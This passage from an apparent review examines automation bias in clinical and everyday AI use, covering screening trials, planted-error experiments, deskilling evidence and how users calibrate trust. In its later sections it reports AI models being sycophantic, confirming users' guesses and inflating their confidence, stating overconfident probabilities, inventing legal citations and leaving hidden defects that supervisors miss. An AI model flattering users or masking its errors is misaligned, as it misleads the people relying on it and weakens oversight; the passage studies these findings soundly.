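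*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes a smaller experiment that also found little benefit from explanations. The 35 neurosurgeons who took part read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. A heat map shows which parts of a scan influenced the model's prediction, but the clinician still has to judge whether those parts are relevant.

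### A screening trial with 106,000 women

Unlike the Michigan experiment, in which the researchers decided how often the AI would be biased, a trial of software in routine use includes only the mistakes the software makes on its own. The best example is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women in the national breast screening programme to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of having two radiologists read each one. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, presents them alongside the trial's earlier reports.

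Among 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. The false alarm rate did not rise, as 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

Finding more cancers is only useful if some of them would otherwise have done harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between two rounds of screening and are often dangerous ones that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or 12 percent lower. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial gives good evidence that AI didn't make interval cancers much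 more common, but only weak evidence that it made them rarer.

This affects how we should read the rise in sensitivity. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 percent.

If AI had found the same extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer appearing later. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers may have been ones that the next round of screening would have caught, so the women got treatment earlier. Some may never have made anyone ill, and treating those does harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths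 from breast cancer.

Even so, this is strong evidence of net benefit. The AI group's results already include any cancers that radiologists overlooked because the AI had missed them. If overreliance had been common enough to outweigh the help, the AI group should have had lower sensitivity or more interval cancers, and it had neither.

Colonoscopy trials had similar results. Sánchez describes one with 685 patients, in which software marked suspicious growths on the video. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and this trial didn't measure cancer or deaths either.

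It is much less clear whether the same is true of chatbots that help with diagnosis. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, scored 76 percent on written cases, and doctors without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with access evidently left a lot of good advice unused, which is underreliance. MASAI can't be taken as evidence about these chatbots, because marking a spot on an image is a narrower job than reasoning about a whole patient.

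### How both kinds of result can be true

The break-even formula for the flight aid used a failure rate f, a gain g when the aid works and a loss L when it fails. The same terms give the software's net effect on accuracy:

N = (1 − f) × g − f × L.

The planted-error studies mostly measure how much harm an error does when it occurs (L). Trials like MASAI measure the net effect (N), which combines harm and benefit at the software's actual failure rate (f). If the software rarely fails, its net effect can be positive even when the harm from an error is large.

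Suppose a hospital used the standard model for 1,000 diagnoses and it was badly biased on 20 of them. Based on the Michigan figures, accuracy would rise by 2.9 points on the other 980 and fall by 11.3 points on the 20, so the model would prevent about 28 errors and cause about two. A trial in that hospital would correctly show that the model helps overall, even though a planted-error study would also be correct in showing that it misleads clinicians when it is biased.

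The model would do net harm if the bias affected more than about 20 percent of diagnoses. This threshold is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 5.2 points. Even if we treat the 11.3-point loss as exact, the break-even rate could be anywhere from 4 to 32 percent.

The gain can also mean different things in different studies. Liu and colleagues describe a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved alone. A probability can't rise tenfold if it starts above 10 percent, so the tenfold figure is probably a ratio of odds. If professionals were right half the time alone, odds ten times as high would make them right 91 percent of the time.

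That is a much larger gain than the Michigan study found. One likely reason is that the 223 professionals' gain comes only from cases where the AI was right, while the Michigan gain includes some ordinary mistakes because the standard model there was only "reasonably accurate". We can't decide whether to buy the software from the tenfold gain and the fall below baseline alone, because we also need to know how often each would happen.

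The average result of a planted-error study does not show whether decision support does more good than harm in practice. Half of the AI advice in the Michigan study came from biased models, and the prescribing software was wrong for half of the patients for whom it was switched on. No hospital would knowingly keep software with so many errors. The errors could also have made participants suspicious, and the studies would then understate how readily people follow a rare mistake. But errors that researchers design to be tempting may fool more people than the errors that real software makes.

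Experiments with planted errors are still the better way to test whether a warning, an explanation or a different screen layout helps people catch mistakes. Goddard points out that in ordinary use nobody knows in advance how often the software will be wrong, so it's hard to say how many doctors a study would need to see enough errors. In an experiment, researchers can plant as many errors as they like. Researchers also used planted errors to show that doctors with training in AI still followed wrong advice.

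A trial in routine care directly tests whether a system helps where it is used, but a good overall result can hide a lot of avoidable harm. We can't know from MASAI which of the interval cancers in the AI group a radiologist would have spotted without AI, so we can't use the trial to work out how much better the programme would be if radiologists caught more of the software's mistakes. Its result also may not apply elsewhere. Sánchez cites a sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, that scored only 0.63 in an independent test of how well it distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

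### Counting both sides in the same clinics

Researchers can also look for errors that real software made and follow what happened to the patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Because these were real treatments with real side effects, the study is better evidence of harm than any simulation. But it can't show whether the software did more harm than good, because it started with wrong readings and left out the patients whose abnormal rhythm the computer correctly identified.

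In a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that used a large language model to advise clinicians, reviewers later examined 1,469 patient visits. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that the reviewers found actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8 percent) and judged that an existing risk to the patient had been fully mitigated in 118 (8.0 percent).

Both numbers are accurate, but either one reported alone would give readers the opposite impression of the software from the other. Subtracting one from the other would also be misleading, because it would suggest that the software made almost no difference. Only 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes, so clinicians seem to have stopped many of the others. The count of benefits leaves out risks that were only partly reduced. Subtraction also treats every visit as equally important,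 so a needless course of antibiotics would count as much as a missed case of meningitis.

A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients avoided this problem by measuring patient outcomes. It found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the software. Two weeks is long enough to see whether an infection has cleared up, but too short to reveal most of the harm from a missed cancer or badly controlled blood pressure.

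## Do expertise and training protect people from automation bias?

Experts are better than novices at catching an AI's mistakes, but they still accept many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists advice from a supposed AI system. When the advice was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists judged fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

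At least three kinds of expertise might help. The first is knowledge of the task, such as a radiologist's deep knowledge of breast cancer. The second is experience with the tool, such as having used an AI program every day for a year. The third is knowledge of how AI fails, such as knowing that these programs often fail on images from an unfamiliar scanner. People can have one of these without the others, and the evidence is best for knowledge of the task.

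### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In Dratsch's study, radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image is. Every mammogram came with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
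|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | −56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | −36.8 points |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists averaged two or three correct answers, and very experienced ones averaged five or six. When the suggestion was right, the most and least experienced groups were only 2.6 points apart. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right would therefore see similar scores from its novices and experts. It might conclude that it could manage without the experts, and learn only when the AI was wrong that novices miss more of its errors.

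The differences in the last column overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice. If a novice would have got 60 percent right alone, for example, then right suggestions raised her score by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The radiologists had suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how much of the 60-point difference was benefit and how much was harm.

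The researchers also made up the suggestions, and Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make. As in other planted-error studies, so many errors could have made the radiologists warier than they would be at work. But no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care. The effect in a real clinic could therefore be larger or smaller than in the table.

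*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the first problem by having nine readers rate the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Experience clearly helped, but thirty readings are too few to show that experts are immune to false alarms.

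Experts seem to have more trouble when the AI misses something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result is similar to that of Skitka's students, who learned to resist some wrong directives but went on missing events the aid hadn't announced.

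### When seniority was enough

A simulation with trainee radiologists found much stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) recruited ten residents in their first three years of training and ten in their fourth or fifth. All the senior residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident judged 15 invented cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Every case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and half of the estimates were deliberately wrong.

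The junior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or another scan, in 77.3 percent of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3 percent when it was wrong. The senior residents scored 90.7 and 89.3 percent. On cancers, where a wrong estimate made the risk look too low, the juniors' score fell from 92 to 48 percent, while the seniors' rose from 88 to 96 percent, probably by chance. The seniors' odds of adopting the AI's mistake were about a tenth of the juniors' (odds ratio 0.09, 95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to about 0.3).

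Fourth-year trainees could resist wrong advice when Dratsch's very experienced radiologists could not, most likely because the trainees had an easier task. They read written descriptions of the scans, so someone else had already examined the images, and the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Anyone who knew that the described features meant cancer could see that a low estimate contradicted them. Dratsch's radiologists had to find the evidence in the image before they could use it to judge the AI's advice. If this is right, expertise protects people mainly when it makes an answer easy to check.

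Residents sometimes followed a wrong AI estimate even when they seemed to have noticed a problem. Residents who were shown a wrong estimate sometimes put the case in the correct BI-RADS category, which suggests that they had understood the findings. In 19.4 percent of those cases, they still chose the next step that followed from the AI's estimate. The juniors also reported less confidence in the wrong estimates than in the right ones, but followed many of the wrong ones anyway.

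Experts who resist a machine's bad advice may also ignore its good advice. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used software that marks possible polyps on the video. Doctors who had done fewer than about 1,000 colonoscopies found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9 percent of patients before they had the software and 39.5 percent while they used it. For more experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before and 26.7 percent during. The researchers suggest that the experienced doctors may have disliked the software and used it less effectively, though they didn't test this.

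### A 20-hour course on AI

If knowing medicine isn't enough, doctors may also need to know how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

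The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint.

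According to the trial's registration, the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the scores combined the final diagnosis with points for listing plausible alternatives, giving evidence for and against each one, and naming sensible next steps. The errors also made the final diagnosis itself less accurate, at 76.1 percent with the flawed advice and 90.5 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

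The average over all six cases understates the effect of the errors on the three cases that contained them. If doctors given flawed advice matched the other doctors' 84.9 percent on the three cases without planted errors, their overall average of 73.3 percent implies a score of about 62 percent on the three cases with errors, a loss of about 23 points before adjustment. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, since only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

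Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, as Sánchez notes, so the results can't show whether it helped. The course may have halved the loss, if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall, or done nothing, if they would have lost 14. Testing it would require four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each split between sound and flawed advice. The trial also had no doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none.

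A general course may not help much. A doctor who has learned that language models make confident mistakes still doesn't know which answers are wrong. To find out, she has to check them all or know enough medicine to spot the errors. Learning about a specific fault would be more useful. If she knew that a program overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80, for example, she would know when to check.

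The tendency to follow wrong advice may also have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by similar amounts under both labels. If people tend to follow wrong advice from any confident source, teaching them how language models work might not address the main cause.

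Skitka's experiment had the comparison group that Qazi's lacked. Explaining commission errors to participants cut those errors by about a third but had no effect on omission errors, which is some evidence that teaching people how they go wrong with machines can help. Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that hospitals teach users how a system reasons and make them feel accountable for their decisions. Teaching seems more promising, since making pilots accountable in the simulator had no significant effect. Training could also be combined with a prompt at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a prompt on 72 AI-trained doctors.

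### What people learn from using a tool

Long experience with a tool could make people better or worse at catching its errors, depending on whether they find out about them. A programmer whose coding assistant misnames a function will know within a minute, because the program won't run. After a few months, she will have a good idea of where the assistant makes that sort of mistake. If the assistant also leaves a security hole in one program out of every hundred, she may not hear about it for years. Each program that seems to work will make her a little more confident in the assistant, including in the security of its code, even though she has learned nothing about how secure the code is.

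The same applies to an assistant that works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps by itself. Its user may see only the finished result. Someone who has watched 50 tasks end well has learned how often the result looks right, but not how often every step was right. Years of use are therefore poor evidence that a person can supervise a tool. Better evidence would be how many of its mistakes the person has caught, and how many they learned about only later.

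### Did Polish doctors lose their skill?

Experience with a tool can also change how well people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using polyp-detecting software in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

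In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent, a fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This looks like deskilling, but the study was observational. It compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Patients in the second period were younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. These differences don't seem to explain the result, because adjusting for age and sex moved the odds ratio for finding an adenoma after the software arrived from 0.73 to 0.69, slightly further from no effect.

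Other differences might explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. If doctors were more hurried that winter, they would have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. It is also unclear whether the later patients were assigned to unaided examinations at random. The doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7 percent was well below the American target of 35 percent, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher detection rates.

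Whatever caused the fall, it seems to have affected mainly the less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. But advanced adenomas and cancers are so rare that the study could have missed a real change.

Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any ability. People with 28 years of practice are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on days without it. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI.

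In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors were moving their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and say it isn't harmful in itself. That may be true while the software is on, but patients examined without it needed a doctor who was still looking for polyps. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

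### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

Pedersen and colleagues tested for deskilling by taking the software away. Their 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in all. Among the experienced doctors, the share of patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres was 28.3 percent before the software and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among the less experienced, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy removed almost all of that rise. Neither group's change was statistically significant.

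The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so vigilance could have lapsed in both countries and recovered in Norway before anyone measured it. The Norwegian measure also left out the smallest polyps, which may account for much of the decline in Poland. The experienced Norwegian doctors also seem to have benefited little from the software, which would have given them less reason to rely on it.

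The trial can't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall of about five points from 28.3 percent. The results for beginners are a little more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies. Together, these studies make lasting deskilling from polyp software look possible but unproven.

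Even a temporary effect would matter for measuring net harm. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points over unaided colonoscopy. If the unaided doctors in those trials were also using AI on other patients, and this had lowered their detection by six points, only about two points would be a gain over their detection before they used AI. Zhou cautions that nobody can tell whether this happened without examining how each trial was run. Still, an unaided group is a sound baseline only if the aid hasn't already changed how its members work.

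### How skill loss would let more errors through

Knowledge of the task is the best-supported protection against an AI's mistakes, so losing it would let more of those mistakes cause harm. Suppose an AI suggests the wrong category for 20 of every 1,000 mammograms. Dratsch's figures suggest that very experienced radiologists would misjudge about 11 of those 20, and inexperienced ones about 16. If years of reliance on AI left an expert no better than a novice, about five more of the AI's errors would get through per 1,000 mammograms. This is only an illustration, because no study has shown a decline that large.

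A better AI could make up for the loss. The number of errors that get through is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people fail to catch. That share is 54.5 percent for the very experienced radiologists and 80.2 percent for the inexperienced ones, and

54.5 / 80.2 = 0.68,

so an AI that made 32 percent fewer errors would fully offset the change from expert to novice. Deskilling can therefore accompany an overall improvement, as it may have done in aviation, where pilots' manual skills can fade while accidents become rarer.

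The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no more serious or harder to catch than the old ones, and that the AI is always available. If the software breaks down or an update makes it worse, the hospital needs people who can recognise the problem and do the job without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that trainees who have always worked with AI might never learn to do this if they look for the software's marks instead of polyps.

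Both letters recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. This would keep skills in use and let a hospital measure them, so it could notice a decline before an emergency. But if the AI helps, patients examined during practice sessions would get worse care. Simulated cases, which van de Sande and colleagues include as an option, avoid this problem.

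## When should a person trust an AI answer, and why is trust so often miscalibrated?

A person should trust an AI answer about as much as the reliability of similar answers warrants, and should check it when the harm a check would prevent outweighs the effort of checking. By that standard, people are often right not to check. Their trust is miscalibrated mainly because they judge an assistant by its usual performance or by how its answers sound, and they can't tell from either which answers are wrong.

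### A correct average isn't enough

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, but trust that is right on average can be too low for some tasks and too high for others. Suppose an assistant gets 99 percent of its translations and 71 percent of its tax answers right. A user who asks both kinds of question equally often and expects 85 percent accuracy on each is right about the average, but she'll waste time checking translations and file tax returns she should have checked.

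Her trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of reliability. They also want trust to be specific. Functional specificity means trusting each function of a system on its own record, so that good translations don't increase trust in its tax advice. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust when conditions change, for example after an update.

A trusting nature doesn't necessarily lead to misplaced trust. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 percent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though this needed further study.

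### When is a check worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c.

Dividing by d × L gives the break-even error rate, c / (d × L), above which checking is worthwhile. The figures below are invented but plausible enough to show how much the cases differ.

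| Answer to check | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking powder for a cake | 2% | 90% | $10 | $0.18 | $1 | 11% |
| Painkiller dose for a child | 1% | 95% | $20,000 | $190 | $1 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Case cited in a court brief | 1% | 99% | $10,000 | $99 | $10 | 1 in 990 |

The cook shouldn't check, because over 100 recipes checking would cost her $100 and save her $18. She'll spoil about two cakes, and each will count as overreliance because she accepted a wrong answer, but preventing those mistakes would have cost more than the cakes were worth. The parent should read the label even if the assistant gets only one dose in 10,000 wrong.

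The lawyer should look the case up, since a court sanctioned the New York lawyers who cited the six invented cases. But looking up a name shows only whether the case exists. To find out whether the judge in a real case ruled the other way, the lawyer has to read the ruling, which might take an hour and cost $300. If reading it has a 90 percent chance of catching the mistake, the break-even rate rises to 3.3 percent. A lawyer who thinks misdescribed cases are rarer than that might not read the ruling, especially if he counts only his own losses. L should also include the client's losses, and people who don't bear the whole loss will tend to check too little.

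The easiest check is to ask the assistant whether it is sure, but this may catch few errors because the system that made the claim also answers the question. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges in two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to a claim or recommendation that they could have checked, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7 percent of the time. We can't tell whether that is too low, because many of the answers may have been harmless, such as a cake recipe, and the records don't show which users checked elsewhere.

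### Why users can't tell which answers are wrong

Applying the rule requires knowing the chance that a particular answer is wrong, but users usually know at most how often the assistant is wrong overall. Suppose an accountant asks 100 questions. Ninety are about common rules, where the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and ten are about obscure ones, where it is wrong once in five. If a check costs $20 and always works, and an error costs $500, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 4 percent. The assistant's average error rate is about 2.1 percent, so an accountant who goes by the average will never check, even on the obscure questions.

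Her errors will cost about $1,045 per 100 questions, and checking every answer would cost $2,000. If she knows which ten questions are obscure, she can check only those for $200. That would leave about $45 in errors, for a total of $245.

Fluent wording makes it harder to know when to trust an AI answer, because wrong answers are as well written as right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people could tell them apart. Participants read a question and a language model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible responses. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

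The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants' estimates did. When one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the model's confidence is higher for the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

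On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of them right. A participant who expected the models to be as accurate as they are in everyday use would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling good answers from bad, but their lack of expertise might.

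Models also express their confidence badly. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a 2026 paper, models rated their confidence in each of the four options on a multiple-choice question. The ratings should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged roughly 135 to 243 percent when the options appeared as a user's answers and 198 to 315 percent when they appeared as the model's own.

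References to authority can mislead too. Biswas and Lin found phrases invoking research, experts or other outside sources in 31.9 percent of the answers that users could have checked, but a written web address in only 1.33 percent. Users who read "studies show" often have no link to follow, although some platforms' saved records may have lost their links.

People can also overestimate d, the chance that their check would work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible failure. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks unsuited to finding the defects, and some saw evidence of them but misread it.

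### Agreement that feels like evidence

An assistant that tends to agree with its user can raise the user's confidence without providing any information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to a perfectly logical user who doesn't know how the assistant picks its examples.

In the experiment, participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the assistant offers 8-10-12. If the guess allows a tenth as many sequences as the true rule, a randomly drawn sequence that fits the guess should make it ten times as likely relative to the true rule. Two such sequences would turn 1-to-1 odds into 100 to 1. But if the assistant picked the sequences because they fitted the guess, it would have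 offered them whichever rule was true, so they are not evidence for either rule.

In general, let h be a possible rule, d₀ what the user has already seen, and d₁ a new example that the assistant draws to match the user's current guess. Averaged over the guesses a user might make and the examples the assistant might offer,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

A large group of such users gets no closer to the truth on average. Each of them nevertheless becomes surer of their own guess.

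Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule from sequences an AI assistant gave them, and varied how the assistant chose the sequences. When it drew them from a random list, 29.5 percent of people found the rule. With GPT-5.1's default behavior, 5.9 percent did, about the same as with a version told to confirm people's guesses (8.4 percent). The default version also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic prompting did.

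Users seem to like sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain instructed one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, that version was 81.9 percent accurate, compared with 59.6 percent for the same model without the instruction. Yet people rated the more accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy.

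Those people were discussing policy or getting comments on their emails, so they had little chance to notice the difference in accuracy. But a developer who used their ratings to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that gave in more easily.

### Success in one field, trust in another

Nobody can test an assistant on everything, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on a different question, and then asked about the first one again.

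These guesses would work well enough if models had human patterns of ability. A person who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly do basic calculus. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model A that can do only arithmetic, and a model B that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. B does at least as well as A on all three. But users who see A's limits will give it only arithmetic, while users who see B do advanced calculus may also give it basic calculus, which it fails.

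With 100 questions of each kind, A gets 100 right and none wrong, and B gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, A scores 100 and B scores 200 − 100k. B is the better model, but it scores lower than A whenever k is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues found this pattern when they combined real models' results with predictions of how people would generalise. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes did serious harm, they could do worse on the questions people would choose for them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may have fewer strange gaps, but the reasoning applies wherever such gaps remain.

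### Will better models solve the problem?

For a fixed task, a better model usually helps, even if people stop checking its answers. Suppose a model errs in 5 percent of answers and its users catch 60 percent of those errors, so 2 percent of answers contain an uncaught error. If users then stop checking, a new model that errs in 1 percent of answers lowers that rate to 1 percent, but one that errs in 3 percent raises it to 3 percent.

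The errors that remain are also harder to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that more capable models produce more convincing mistakes, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Users get less practice at spotting errors, too. Someone who reads 20 answers a day will meet an error about once a day if 5 percent are wrong, but only once in 50 days if 0.1 percent are. It also takes longer to learn how reliable the assistant is. A user would need about 300 checks in a row without an error to be reasonably sure the error rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

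Paying people to stay alert gets expensive. Suppose an employer pays a bonus B for each correct result, and a worker who puts in effort e catches a share q(e) of the AI's errors. A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay by B × p × q′(e), where q′(e) is the extra share of errors caught per unit of effort. The worker will make that effort only if it covers the extra cost, c′(e), so the bonus has to be at least

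B = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)).

If the AI's error rate falls to a tenth, the bonus for accuracy must be ten times as large to get the same effort from workers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this, in which the cost grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof applies to schemes that pay only for accurate results. An employer could avoid the problem by inserting known errors and paying workers who find them.

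Better models will probably reduce the errors that get through on any given task. Total harm may still rise if people use the models for far more tasks, or for riskier ones. If the error rate falls to a fifth of its previous level but people rely on ten times as many answers, twice as many errors will get through.

### People also reject good advice

Long before chatbots, researchers worried that people trusted computers too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to predict how well business students would do, then to choose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would decide their bonus. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them.

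Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite, that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. Both findings can be right if people trust a system at first and lose that trust when they see it fail. With chatbots, this could lead users to trust the wrong answers. A user might give up on an assistant after an obvious arithmetic error but accept invented citations because nothing about them looks wrong.

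The best-known evidence of underreliance on chatbots is the diagnosis trial described earlier, in which doctors with GPT-4 did little better than those without it and much worse than GPT-4 alone. The trial, run in late 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 higher).

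Some doctors may have rejected good advice, and others may never have received it. The researchers had refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 by itself, but the doctors wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a model once or never. Sánchez points out that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations.

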